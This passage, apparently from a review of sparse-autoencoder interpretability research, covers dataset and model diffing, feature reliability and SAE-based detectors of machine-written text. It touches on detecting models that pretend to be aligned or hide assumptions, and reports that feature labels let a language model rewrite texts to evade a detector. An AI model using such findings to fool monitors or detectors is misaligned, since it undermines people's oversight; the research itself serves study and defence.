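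To test the method, the researchers hid 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The hidden texts were of three kinds: Croatian with many emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE's candidates included relevant pairs of features for all three kinds. A language model that read the whole dataset found the patterns only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

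In a larger test with 10,000 texts, the SAE's candidates still included relevant pairs when only 0.1% of the texts were artificial. The language model read the texts in ten batches. When 1% were artificial, the language model found the link between baseball and slang in all ten batches, but found the link between Croatian and emojis in only one.

This test is fairly generous to the SAE because the researchers knew the answers and used keywords to decide which candidates were relevant. A pair could count as relevant to the Croatian texts if one label mentioned Russian or Slavic, and to the baseball texts if one mentioned sport. Such a loose match is good enough for a lead, because anyone who opened the texts would see that they were in Croatian. But the test doesn't show how quickly someone who didn't know the answer would pick the right pair from the list.

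On real data, the researchers relabelled both features in each candidate pair, had a judge mark which texts contained each property, and recalculated the NPMI from these marks. The SAE's pairs generally scored higher than those from a language model or a traditional topic model. In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language appeared alongside features for race, gender and religion.

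In the Pile, question-and-answer features correlated with software features because of text from the programming site Stack Exchange, and biographical features correlated with category-listing features because of text from Wikipedia. In each case, the useful finding was broader than any single feature, and a person had to infer it from several feature pairs and the texts behind them. The language model also detected that programming text in the Pile tends to be in question-and-answer form.

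### "I hope it is correct"

The most complete case is Tulu-3, an open model that Lambert and colleagues finetuned from Llama 3.1 8B on public examples of prompts and ideal responses. A model can learn accidental patterns from such data, and Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 of these examples for features in the prompts that occurred together with unrelated features in the responses.

Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts were correlated with "hope" features in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many responses to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model asked to find correlations in the same data did not find this one.

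The researchers next tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, and what would trigger it. They compared parts of the dataset and identified five properties of prompts that might matter, including whether a problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. They confirmed that maths prompts whose responses contained the phrase tended to have these properties. They then wrote new prompts that varied each property and recorded Tulu-3's responses.

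Tulu-3 had learned to write the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. The phrase came from maths examples, but intermediate coding questions with both properties could also trigger it. Questions with one part and no character triggered it less often. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is built on the same base model, never used the phrase.

The "hope" features gave the researchers a rough lead, and could have directed them to the right examples even if they had been active on every kind of hope. Anyone can test the final result without an SAE by checking whether a fixed phrase appears in new answers. A simple count of repeated sentences might also have found the phrase, because its wording is always the same, but the researchers compared the SAE only with a language model.

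The phrase came from a formatting instruction that the dataset's creators had given to the model that wrote the examples, although it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn it. The case still shows how a researcher who didn't know about the instruction could get from an odd correlation to a tested claim about a model's behaviour.

### Sorting and searching by style

Ordinary text embeddings tend to group texts by subject. SAE features have labels, so a researcher can keep only those related to tone or reasoning, for example. Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two texts as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either.

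Researchers grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems using the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". One group of solutions used words such as "First" and "Then", another connected steps with "so" and "since", and a third calculated directly with little explanation. Embeddings grouped the same solutions by content, such as money or time, even when the researchers instructed the embedding model to focus on reasoning.

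But the method failed to sort tweets by sentiment or emotion, as did the embeddings. Because the similarity measure counts every feature equally, feature splitting directly distorts the result. If an SAE has many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, the method may separate one kind of sadness from another before it separates sadness from surprise.

The retrieval task is to rank texts by a property such as "the response is stuck in a loop". The researchers find features whose labels resemble the query, have a language model choose and rank the relevant ones, and then score each text by a weighted sum of those features' values. They tested this method on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each.

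The metric was mean average precision. For each relevant text, it takes the share of texts ranked at or above it that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant texts and they rank first and fourth, the score is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. The strongest competing method used OpenAI embeddings and had a language model write example phrases for each query.

| Collection | OpenAI embeddings with example phrases | SAE features | Both combined |
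|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE did clearly better on three collections, about the same on two and worse on one. Combining the two methods was best on five of the six, which suggests that they make different mistakes. For the query about loops, plain embeddings returned texts that discussed repetition, while the SAE returned texts that repeated themselves. But the SAE did much worse at finding prompts that asked for a fictional story (0.110 compared with 0.719), even though it had a feature for creative writing requests.

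Retrieval requires more accurate features than comparing two datasets does, because mistakes on individual texts no longer cancel out. Relying almost entirely on the single best-matching feature gave poor results on all six collections. Jiang and colleagues say the feature labels were too narrow and imprecise, so they had to combine several features to cover one property.

### Limits of the reader

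Jiang and colleagues list feature absorption among the faults their method inherits. They also warn that the SAE can suggest only properties it learned from its training data. Their SAE was trained on chat conversations, and retrieval tended to work better on text from chatbots. New labels based on the Pile improved the results on similar text. SAE features also take more compute than ordinary embeddings.

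Smaller SAEs made the problem worse. The researchers repeated the main tests with public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. With an SAE of about 16,000 features, they found none of the hidden correlations, and no feature had "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label. With one of about 65,000 features, they found some of the correlations but got many more false leads. For retrieval, the number of features mattered more than the size of the reader model.

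### Comparing models word by word

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict the same existing text, whereas the method above compares what models write. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. But a single average over millions of words hides where each model does better.

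Tjuatja and Neubig describe each word with 770 numbers, of which 768 are an embedding of the word in its context and two are the probabilities that the two models gave it. They train an SAE with 3,000 features on these descriptions. An SAE could reconstruct most of the input while ignoring the two probabilities, so they scale up the probabilities until these account for 70% of the input's total magnitude. Features can then represent something like "exclamation marks after emotional statements, where the second model does better".

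These features also needed filtering and some relabeling. The researchers kept a feature only if the two models' probabilities differed enough on the words that activated it most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label for each remaining feature and checked it against more examples. The researchers rewrote labels that were slightly wrong and discarded features with no coherent meaning.

They applied the method to about 80 million words, using the OLMo 2 and Llama 2 open model families. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a perplexity of 8.76, compared with 9.80 for the 7-billion-parameter one. They used the features to trace part of this gap to archival formatting and to dialect and non-standard spellings. A version of the smaller OLMo 2 model further trained on human preferences had a much worse perplexity, 12.76, but was better at predicting set phrases such as "have a word with".

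Perplexity was a poor guide to how many differences there were between two models. OLMo 2 and Llama 2 models of the same size differed in perplexity by less than 0.1, yet comparing them produced the most features. For example, OLMo 2 was better at predicting semicolons and commas, and Llama 2 was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks.

To see whether these differences also affect what the models write, Tjuatja and Neubig generated 500 texts with each of the two 13-billion-parameter models and counted eight strings that the features suggested would differ in frequency. Six differed significantly in the expected direction at a threshold of 0.05 per test, but only three (tabs, "https" and commas) would pass if that threshold were divided by eight to allow for the number of tests. A seventh string, the old-fashioned "morrow", did not appear in the sample. In 5,000 further texts, Llama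 2 wrote it 20 times and OLMo 2 never did.

This is decent evidence that some features predict behaviour outside the data that produced them. But Tjuatja and Neubig relied mostly on their own reading of the features, and didn't test whether a language model given the same words and probabilities would find the same patterns.

### A better language-model baseline

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of comparison for the method of Jiang and colleagues, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. The two papers share an author, Neel Nanda. Kempf and colleagues improved both the SAE method and its rival. Their SAE method gave the reader the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions. The rival method had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between each pair of answers, then clustered the differences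 and summarised each cluster as a hypothesis. It dropped clusters in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

They also objected to how Jiang and colleagues had scored hypotheses. A difference in frequency mixes two things: how often a property applies, $f$, and how often it then points to the right model, $\text{acc}$. In a comparison of two models, the combined score is

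$$f \cdot (2\,\text{acc} - 1)$$

A property that applies to 10% of answers and always identifies the right model scores $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. A property that applies to every answer but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, gets the same score. A rare but reliable sign of dangerous behaviour could therefore score low. This weakens the earlier claim that SAEs find "bigger differences", since a bigger difference isn't necessarily a more useful one.

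Kempf and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder method and a language-model method to generate hypotheses from answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. Across three pairs of models, the two methods' hypotheses had similar accuracy and frequency, and language models rated them about equally interesting. The language-model method described behaviour at a higher level, and the judge usually accepted more of its hypotheses.

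The first pair was an ordinary Qwen model and a version finetuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language-model method described it plainly, while one SAE hypothesis was that the finetuned model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. That hypothesis was right 91% of the time when it applied, so the features had detected a real difference but mixed it with an irrelevant detail. Only the language-model method found that the finetuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

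The second pair was two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer one used tables in 13.9% of answers, compared with 0.7% for the older one. The language-model method described this as using tables to organise information, and the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up a table. The SAE hypotheses were more accurate (72.3% compared with 63.4%), and only they directly covered the increase in mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs for such low-level details and language models for broader behaviour.

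The study compared only two models at a time, whereas the SAE's advantages in quality and cost were clearest when Jiang and colleagues compared ten. The study also didn't report costs, and the rival method used an inexpensive 2025 model, so it might do better with a current frontier model.

Both methods failed on the third pair. One of the models had learned to assume that the user was female, which shows in its answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and even on those, both models made it in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A reader model can't detect a difference that is missing from the text. In the study by Cywiński and colleagues, features had helped the investigator, but they came from the model's own activations, on better-suited questions.

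## How clean a feature must be for each use

Defenders and critics of SAEs accept most of the results described so far but draw different conclusions, largely because they want to use features for different purposes.

### What people want features for

Peng and colleagues divide the uses by whether a person supplies the concept or gets it back as the answer. Detecting mentions of dogs and making a chatbot less sycophantic are examples of the first kind, which they call acting on a known concept. They call the second kind discovering unknown concepts, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. An unknown concept in this sense can still be familiar, since a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

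They say SAEs do poorly on known concepts because SAEs discard information that a detector could use, and because developers train models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat at steering. They think rival methods are much less suited to listing concepts that nobody has thought of.

The case for tolerating faulty features depends on a direct check like the one in HypotheSAEs, where a language model marks the headlines for surprise without using the feature. The final count uses those marks, so it would be the same even if the feature missed half of the surprising headlines. In a detector, which relies on the feature itself, the same fault would produce wrong answers.

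In the discussion below the post by Smith and colleagues, a member of the Google DeepMind team said it had originally hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break an activation down completely. The team thought a decent approximation might still be enough to debug strange behaviour or catch a model that only pretends to be aligned. But it argued that features good enough for such difficult tasks should already beat simple methods at something. The few clear wins it knew of mostly involved contrived settings or easy concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text).

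The researcher who was unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than cheaper methods is apparently on the same team. This researcher compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that nobody defined in advance. Such groups can be useful even if another algorithm would have grouped the data differently. According to the DeepMind post, if rough groups are good enough, researchers could accept a worse SAE in return for much cheaper training.

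Marks agreed with the comparison to clustering but didn't find it disappointing. He doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be worth much more than the vague, approximate kind. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should already be useful. He conceded that people whose safety plans required exhaustive and accurate interpretability had good reason to lower their hopes.

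Marks also disagreed that most of the value lies in discovery, putting its share at only about 35%. He expected more value from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolates the part that matters. For example, a model might be giving the answer it considers correct, or the answer it expects the user to consider correct. If the two answers agree on every question in the training data, a linear probe can't learn to tell which one the model is giving, but someone who understood the model's features might be able to. Another commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice if developers put serious effort into creating data that separates the two cases.

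Telling two motives apart seems to require cleaner features than discovery does. If no data separates the motives, there is also no data for checking a feature's label, so the investigator has to trust the label. A feature that was active with both motives would not help. A vaguely interpretable feature might be enough to raise a suspicion, but it seems unlikely to settle the question.

Another commenter asked which concept a feature should match. A model might track something that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. A feature that matched the model's concept would look slightly inaccurate on a benchmark built by people, but it might better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing features against the model's behaviour instead, for example by using them to predict whether it will refuse a request.

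### What a check can catch

The argument that checking makes up for faulty features works better for some faults than for others. A feature can be active on texts that lack the concept (a false activation) or inactive on texts that have it (a missed activation). Its label can describe the wrong concept, or the SAE may have no feature for the concept.

| Error | Effect on a hypothesis that someone checks directly | Effect on a detector that runs unchecked |
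|---|---|---|
| False activation | The check corrects or rejects the hypothesis | False alarms |
| Missed activation | The check corrects the count, but only if someone proposes the hypothesis | Missed cases |
| Wrong label | The check rejects the label, though the real pattern may stay hidden | The detector may work, but people misunderstand it |
| Missing concept | Nobody proposes the hypothesis | There is no feature to use |

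False activations are the easiest to catch. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" is also active on headlines about celebrities, and only the celebrity headlines attract clicks. A researcher who marks which headlines are surprising will find that surprise has no effect on clicks and drop the hypothesis after wasting a little time.

This works because anyone can read a headline and judge whether it mentions surprise. In the rhyme case, nobody could check the "rabbit" feature against the text this way.

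Researchers can test explanations of a model's internals by intervening, but an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, who studied a direction with two components. One tracked a concept but didn't affect the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Copying the direction's value from one prompt to another changed the model's answer through a route the model hadn't been using. A researcher who looked only at the answer would have concluded that the model normally uses this direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want evidence about alternative routes before they accept a claim about a mechanism.

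Wrong labels can also pass a careless check. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, imagine a feature that is active on "Tom" only after the word "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", a label that mentions only "Tom" will get a perfect score. The mistake shows up only in texts where "Tom" appears without "Hello".

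To see how common this is, they informally tested some of their own labels. They had language models turn each label into a search pattern, then compared the pattern's matches with the feature's activity. About half of the labels fit almost perfectly (F1 above 0.995), and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Missed activations are a more serious problem because they can keep researchers from proposing a hypothesis. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 headlines, 100 mention surprise and win 70% of the time, while the others win 48%. A perfect feature would show a 22-percentage-point difference, which is 4.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

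Suppose the feature is active on only 30 of the 100, and those 30 also win 70% of the time. The difference hardly changes, at 20 points, but because it rests on far fewer headlines, it is only 2.4 times its standard error. Movva and colleagues searched 288 features in their headline study, and if none had a real effect, about five would still show a difference this clear by chance. A real effect could easily miss the shortlist, and then nobody would mark the headlines for surprise.

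### Several chances to notice something

An investigator often has more than one chance to notice a concept. Suppose a model has a hidden habit, and an SAE has five features related to it. Each feature has a probability of 0.3 of appearing on the list that the investigator reads. If the features appear independently, the probability that at least one is on the list is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 1 - 0.168 \approx 0.83$$

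The investigator has an 83% chance of getting a lead. A detector that uses one feature with 30% recall misses 70% of cases.

Under the same assumption, a detector that raises an alarm whenever any of the five features is active would catch 83% of cases. But if each feature is wrongly active on 5% of ordinary texts, the detector would also flag $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, of them. That would be too many for a company that monitors millions of conversations to read, although an investigator can dismiss a bad lead after a few minutes of reading.

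The 83% also depends heavily on the five features appearing independently. Suppose half of the transcripts are in English, and the features work only in English. Each feature appears with probability 0.6 on an English transcript and never on the others, so its overall probability is still 0.3. The chance of seeing at least one falls to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^5)$, or 49%. If the five features always appeared together, the chance would be 30%.

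Features can easily fail for the same reason. The SAE's training data may have contained little text of the relevant kind. Or the model may have refused the investigator's question without using its secret, as Cywiński and colleagues suggested, in which case there was nothing for any feature to detect.

Competition between features is another reason to doubt that they are independent. If a TopK SAE keeps the three highest-scoring features, and the top four scores are 9, 6, 4.1 and 4.0, it keeps the feature at 4.1 by a margin of only 0.1. A slight rewording of the input could push that feature below the cutoff without changing the meaning.

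Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone paraphrases a text that activated it:

$$S_i = \Pr(\text{feature } i \text{ is active on the paraphrase} \mid \text{it is active on the original})$$

They trained SAEs of several sizes on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared features active on at least half of all tokens with rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5%. The common features almost always survived a paraphrase. For rare features, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as they raised the number of active features from 32 to 128. The SAE's total size made hardly any difference. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

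Allowing more active features also improved reconstruction, so someone choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would tend to pick one with less reliable rare features. Investigators often want the rare features, because common ones are less likely to point to anything unusual. Huang and colleagues partly solved this problem by adding a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their close competitors. It raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

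Not every dropout is an error. A paraphrase may remove the very word that a feature is meant to detect, as the researchers acknowledge.

Competition between features could raise or lower the 83%. Many strong but unrelated features in a text might push out all five related ones at once, leaving the investigator with no lead. But if one of the five loses its place to another of the five, the investigator still has a lead. Huang and colleagues measured features individually, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

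### Concepts without a feature

Extra chances don't help if the SAE never learned the concept. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a theory of which concepts a small SAE will lack. They start from the idea behind SAEs that a language model builds its representation of each text from a few basic features out of a very large set. They prove that, under some further conditions, an SAE too small to hold the whole set will approximately learn the most common basic features, and larger SAEs will add progressively rarer ones.

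They give the analogy of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might invent a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person would have to combine the word with another that means "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better, even in a small vocabulary.

The three researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger size. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes, as the earlier work on splitting would predict, but came back in the largest SAEs.

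These results are an encouraging sign that common features are stable, but they also suggest that a small SAE is a poor tool for finding rare concepts. This would fit the hidden-text experiment in the previous section, where an SAE with about 16,000 features had no label that mentioned Croatian.

A larger SAE may not be enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained SAEs with the same number of features. They also set the average number of active features in each SAE to the correct value. When some of the true features were much rarer than others, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

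These SAEs had room for the rare features and still didn't learn them. The theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg applies to an SAE whose reconstruction is close to the best possible, and ordinary training may not get that close. Whatever the reason, an investigator who finds no suspicious features has learned little about rare concepts, and can't run a direct check without a hypothesis to test.

### Random features and random models

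An SAE's features might look good even if they reflect little training. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

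The version with limited movement nearly matched ordinary SAEs. With the BatchTopK design, which applies the TopK rule across a batch of tokens, its labels had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. It also matched or beat them at editing single facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language it says Parisians speak. The versions with fully fixed parts had more mixed results on Gemma.

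| Measure | Full training | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed (JumpReLU design) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature (BatchTopK design) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK design) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the detection task. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random features do well on it because the test uses the best of tens of thousands, and for almost any concept a few will match by chance.

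Even with the limit of 0.8, the features in the most successful version could move much closer to real concepts than random directions would be. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. A feature that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

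Discovery depends mainly on which texts activate a feature. Both versions that restricted the directions still let the encoder learn this, so the version with a fixed encoder is the more relevant comparison. Only about 30% of its features had a label accuracy above 0.7, which is clearly worse for anyone who has to read the labels, although some features might still provide useful leads.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, SAEs trained on models with random weights got label scores similar to those from trained models, especially for larger models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance,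 so the labelling test doesn't give high scores to everything.

One possible explanation is that the features come from the text. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few concepts, $x = Dz$, where most values in $z$ are zero. If a random layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few concepts are still active, now along new directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that much of this structure can remain after them.

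The features did differ in sophistication, however. In the random models, they stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

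None of these experiments tested whether features help people discover anything. Label scores are weak evidence, which is a serious problem for claims about a model's plans or motives but matters less to a researcher who only wants to know what a collection of texts contains. Even a feature from an untrained model, if it responded to the word "hope", might have led someone to Tulu-3's "I hope it is correct". But a feature tied to single words would have been much less likely to reveal the toxic persona that connected bad car advice with robbing a bank.

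The closest comparison for discovery comes from Movva and colleagues, who got fewer significant hypotheses when they replaced the SAE features with alternatives. But none of the alternatives was an SAE with random parts, so we don't know how many good hypotheses random features would produce.

### Known concepts where features helped

The division between known and unknown concepts doesn't fit every result. Marks pointed to SHIFT, a method he and his colleagues applied to a biography classifier that relied partly on gender, which it was supposed to ignore. A person interprets the features to identify the ones related to gender, then blocks them. The concept is known from the start, so the method doesn't have to discover the problem.

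Marks was impressed that SHIFT can remove the bias without labelled data that isolates gender. He knew of only one other technique that could do this, the concept bottleneck network, which bases its predictions on concepts that people choose before training.

A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also did well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thought the general argument was sound. Words such as "she" and "his" reveal gender, so deleting them is an obvious solution, but nobody could write a similar list for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

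SHIFT requires more of its features than discovery does. If the person choosing which features to block overlooks one that carries gender, the classifier can keep using it. The classifier may also lose information it needs if a blocked feature carries occupation as well as gender. Without labelled data, either mistake would be hard to notice.

Dugan and colleagues had a clearer success with a known concept, whether a language model had written a text. They ran texts through Gemma-2-2B, recorded each SAE feature's highest value at four layers, and trained a logistic regression on these values. One version of the detector used only features whose labels scored above 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy.

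They compared this approach with a version of Gemma finetuned to detect machine-written text and a classifier based on 930 features of style, such as punctuation and parts of speech. The SAEs in the table had some extra training on texts from this task. The numbers are AUROC scores.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of text | Unfamiliar texts (COLING test set) | Unfamiliar texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
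| Features of style | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Finetuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| All SAE features | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| SAE features with reliable labels | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The SAE detectors did better than finetuned Gemma on unfamiliar texts. Researchers had hoped to find this advantage in the tests of early 2025 but did not. However, the main comparison leaves out the method that performed best in those tests, a linear probe on the original activations. Finetuning may have made Gemma too dependent on its training texts. If so, a linear probe on Gemma without finetuning might have done just as well as the SAE detectors. When Dugan and colleagues trained SAEs on the finetuned model's activations, the resulting detector also did poorly on the COLING test set, scoring 0.831.

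The study also involved both discovery and detection, because the researchers wanted to detect machine-written text but didn't know which signs would identify it. In academic peer reviews, one of the strongest signs of GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 machine-written reviews and 11 human ones. Human reviewers were much more likely to use "see" to direct the reader to another part of the review.

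A detector like this could work well even with wrong labels, but accurate labels matter here because Dugan and colleagues want people to be able to inspect and challenge its decisions, for instance when it flags a student's essay. They tested the labels by having a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled property at a time. If a label is right, removing that property should change the detector's score about as much as switching off the feature.

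Using only features with reliable labels raised the correlation between the two across features from 0.74 to 0.80 on peer reviews and from 0.52 to 0.54 on general texts. The explanations therefore became somewhat more accurate, with little loss in detection.

The labels were also accurate enough to help someone evade the detector. Asking a language model to make machine-written texts sound more human changed the detector's verdict on at most 8.7% of them. Giving the model the active features and their labels, and repeating the process three times, changed the verdict on 60% to 100%, depending on the detector and the dataset.

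A student accused of using a chatbot sees only the explanation for one essay, so they can't test its label on new texts as a researcher with a hypothesis can. Many labels are too broad, and if this one is, the student may argue against a reason the detector didn't use.
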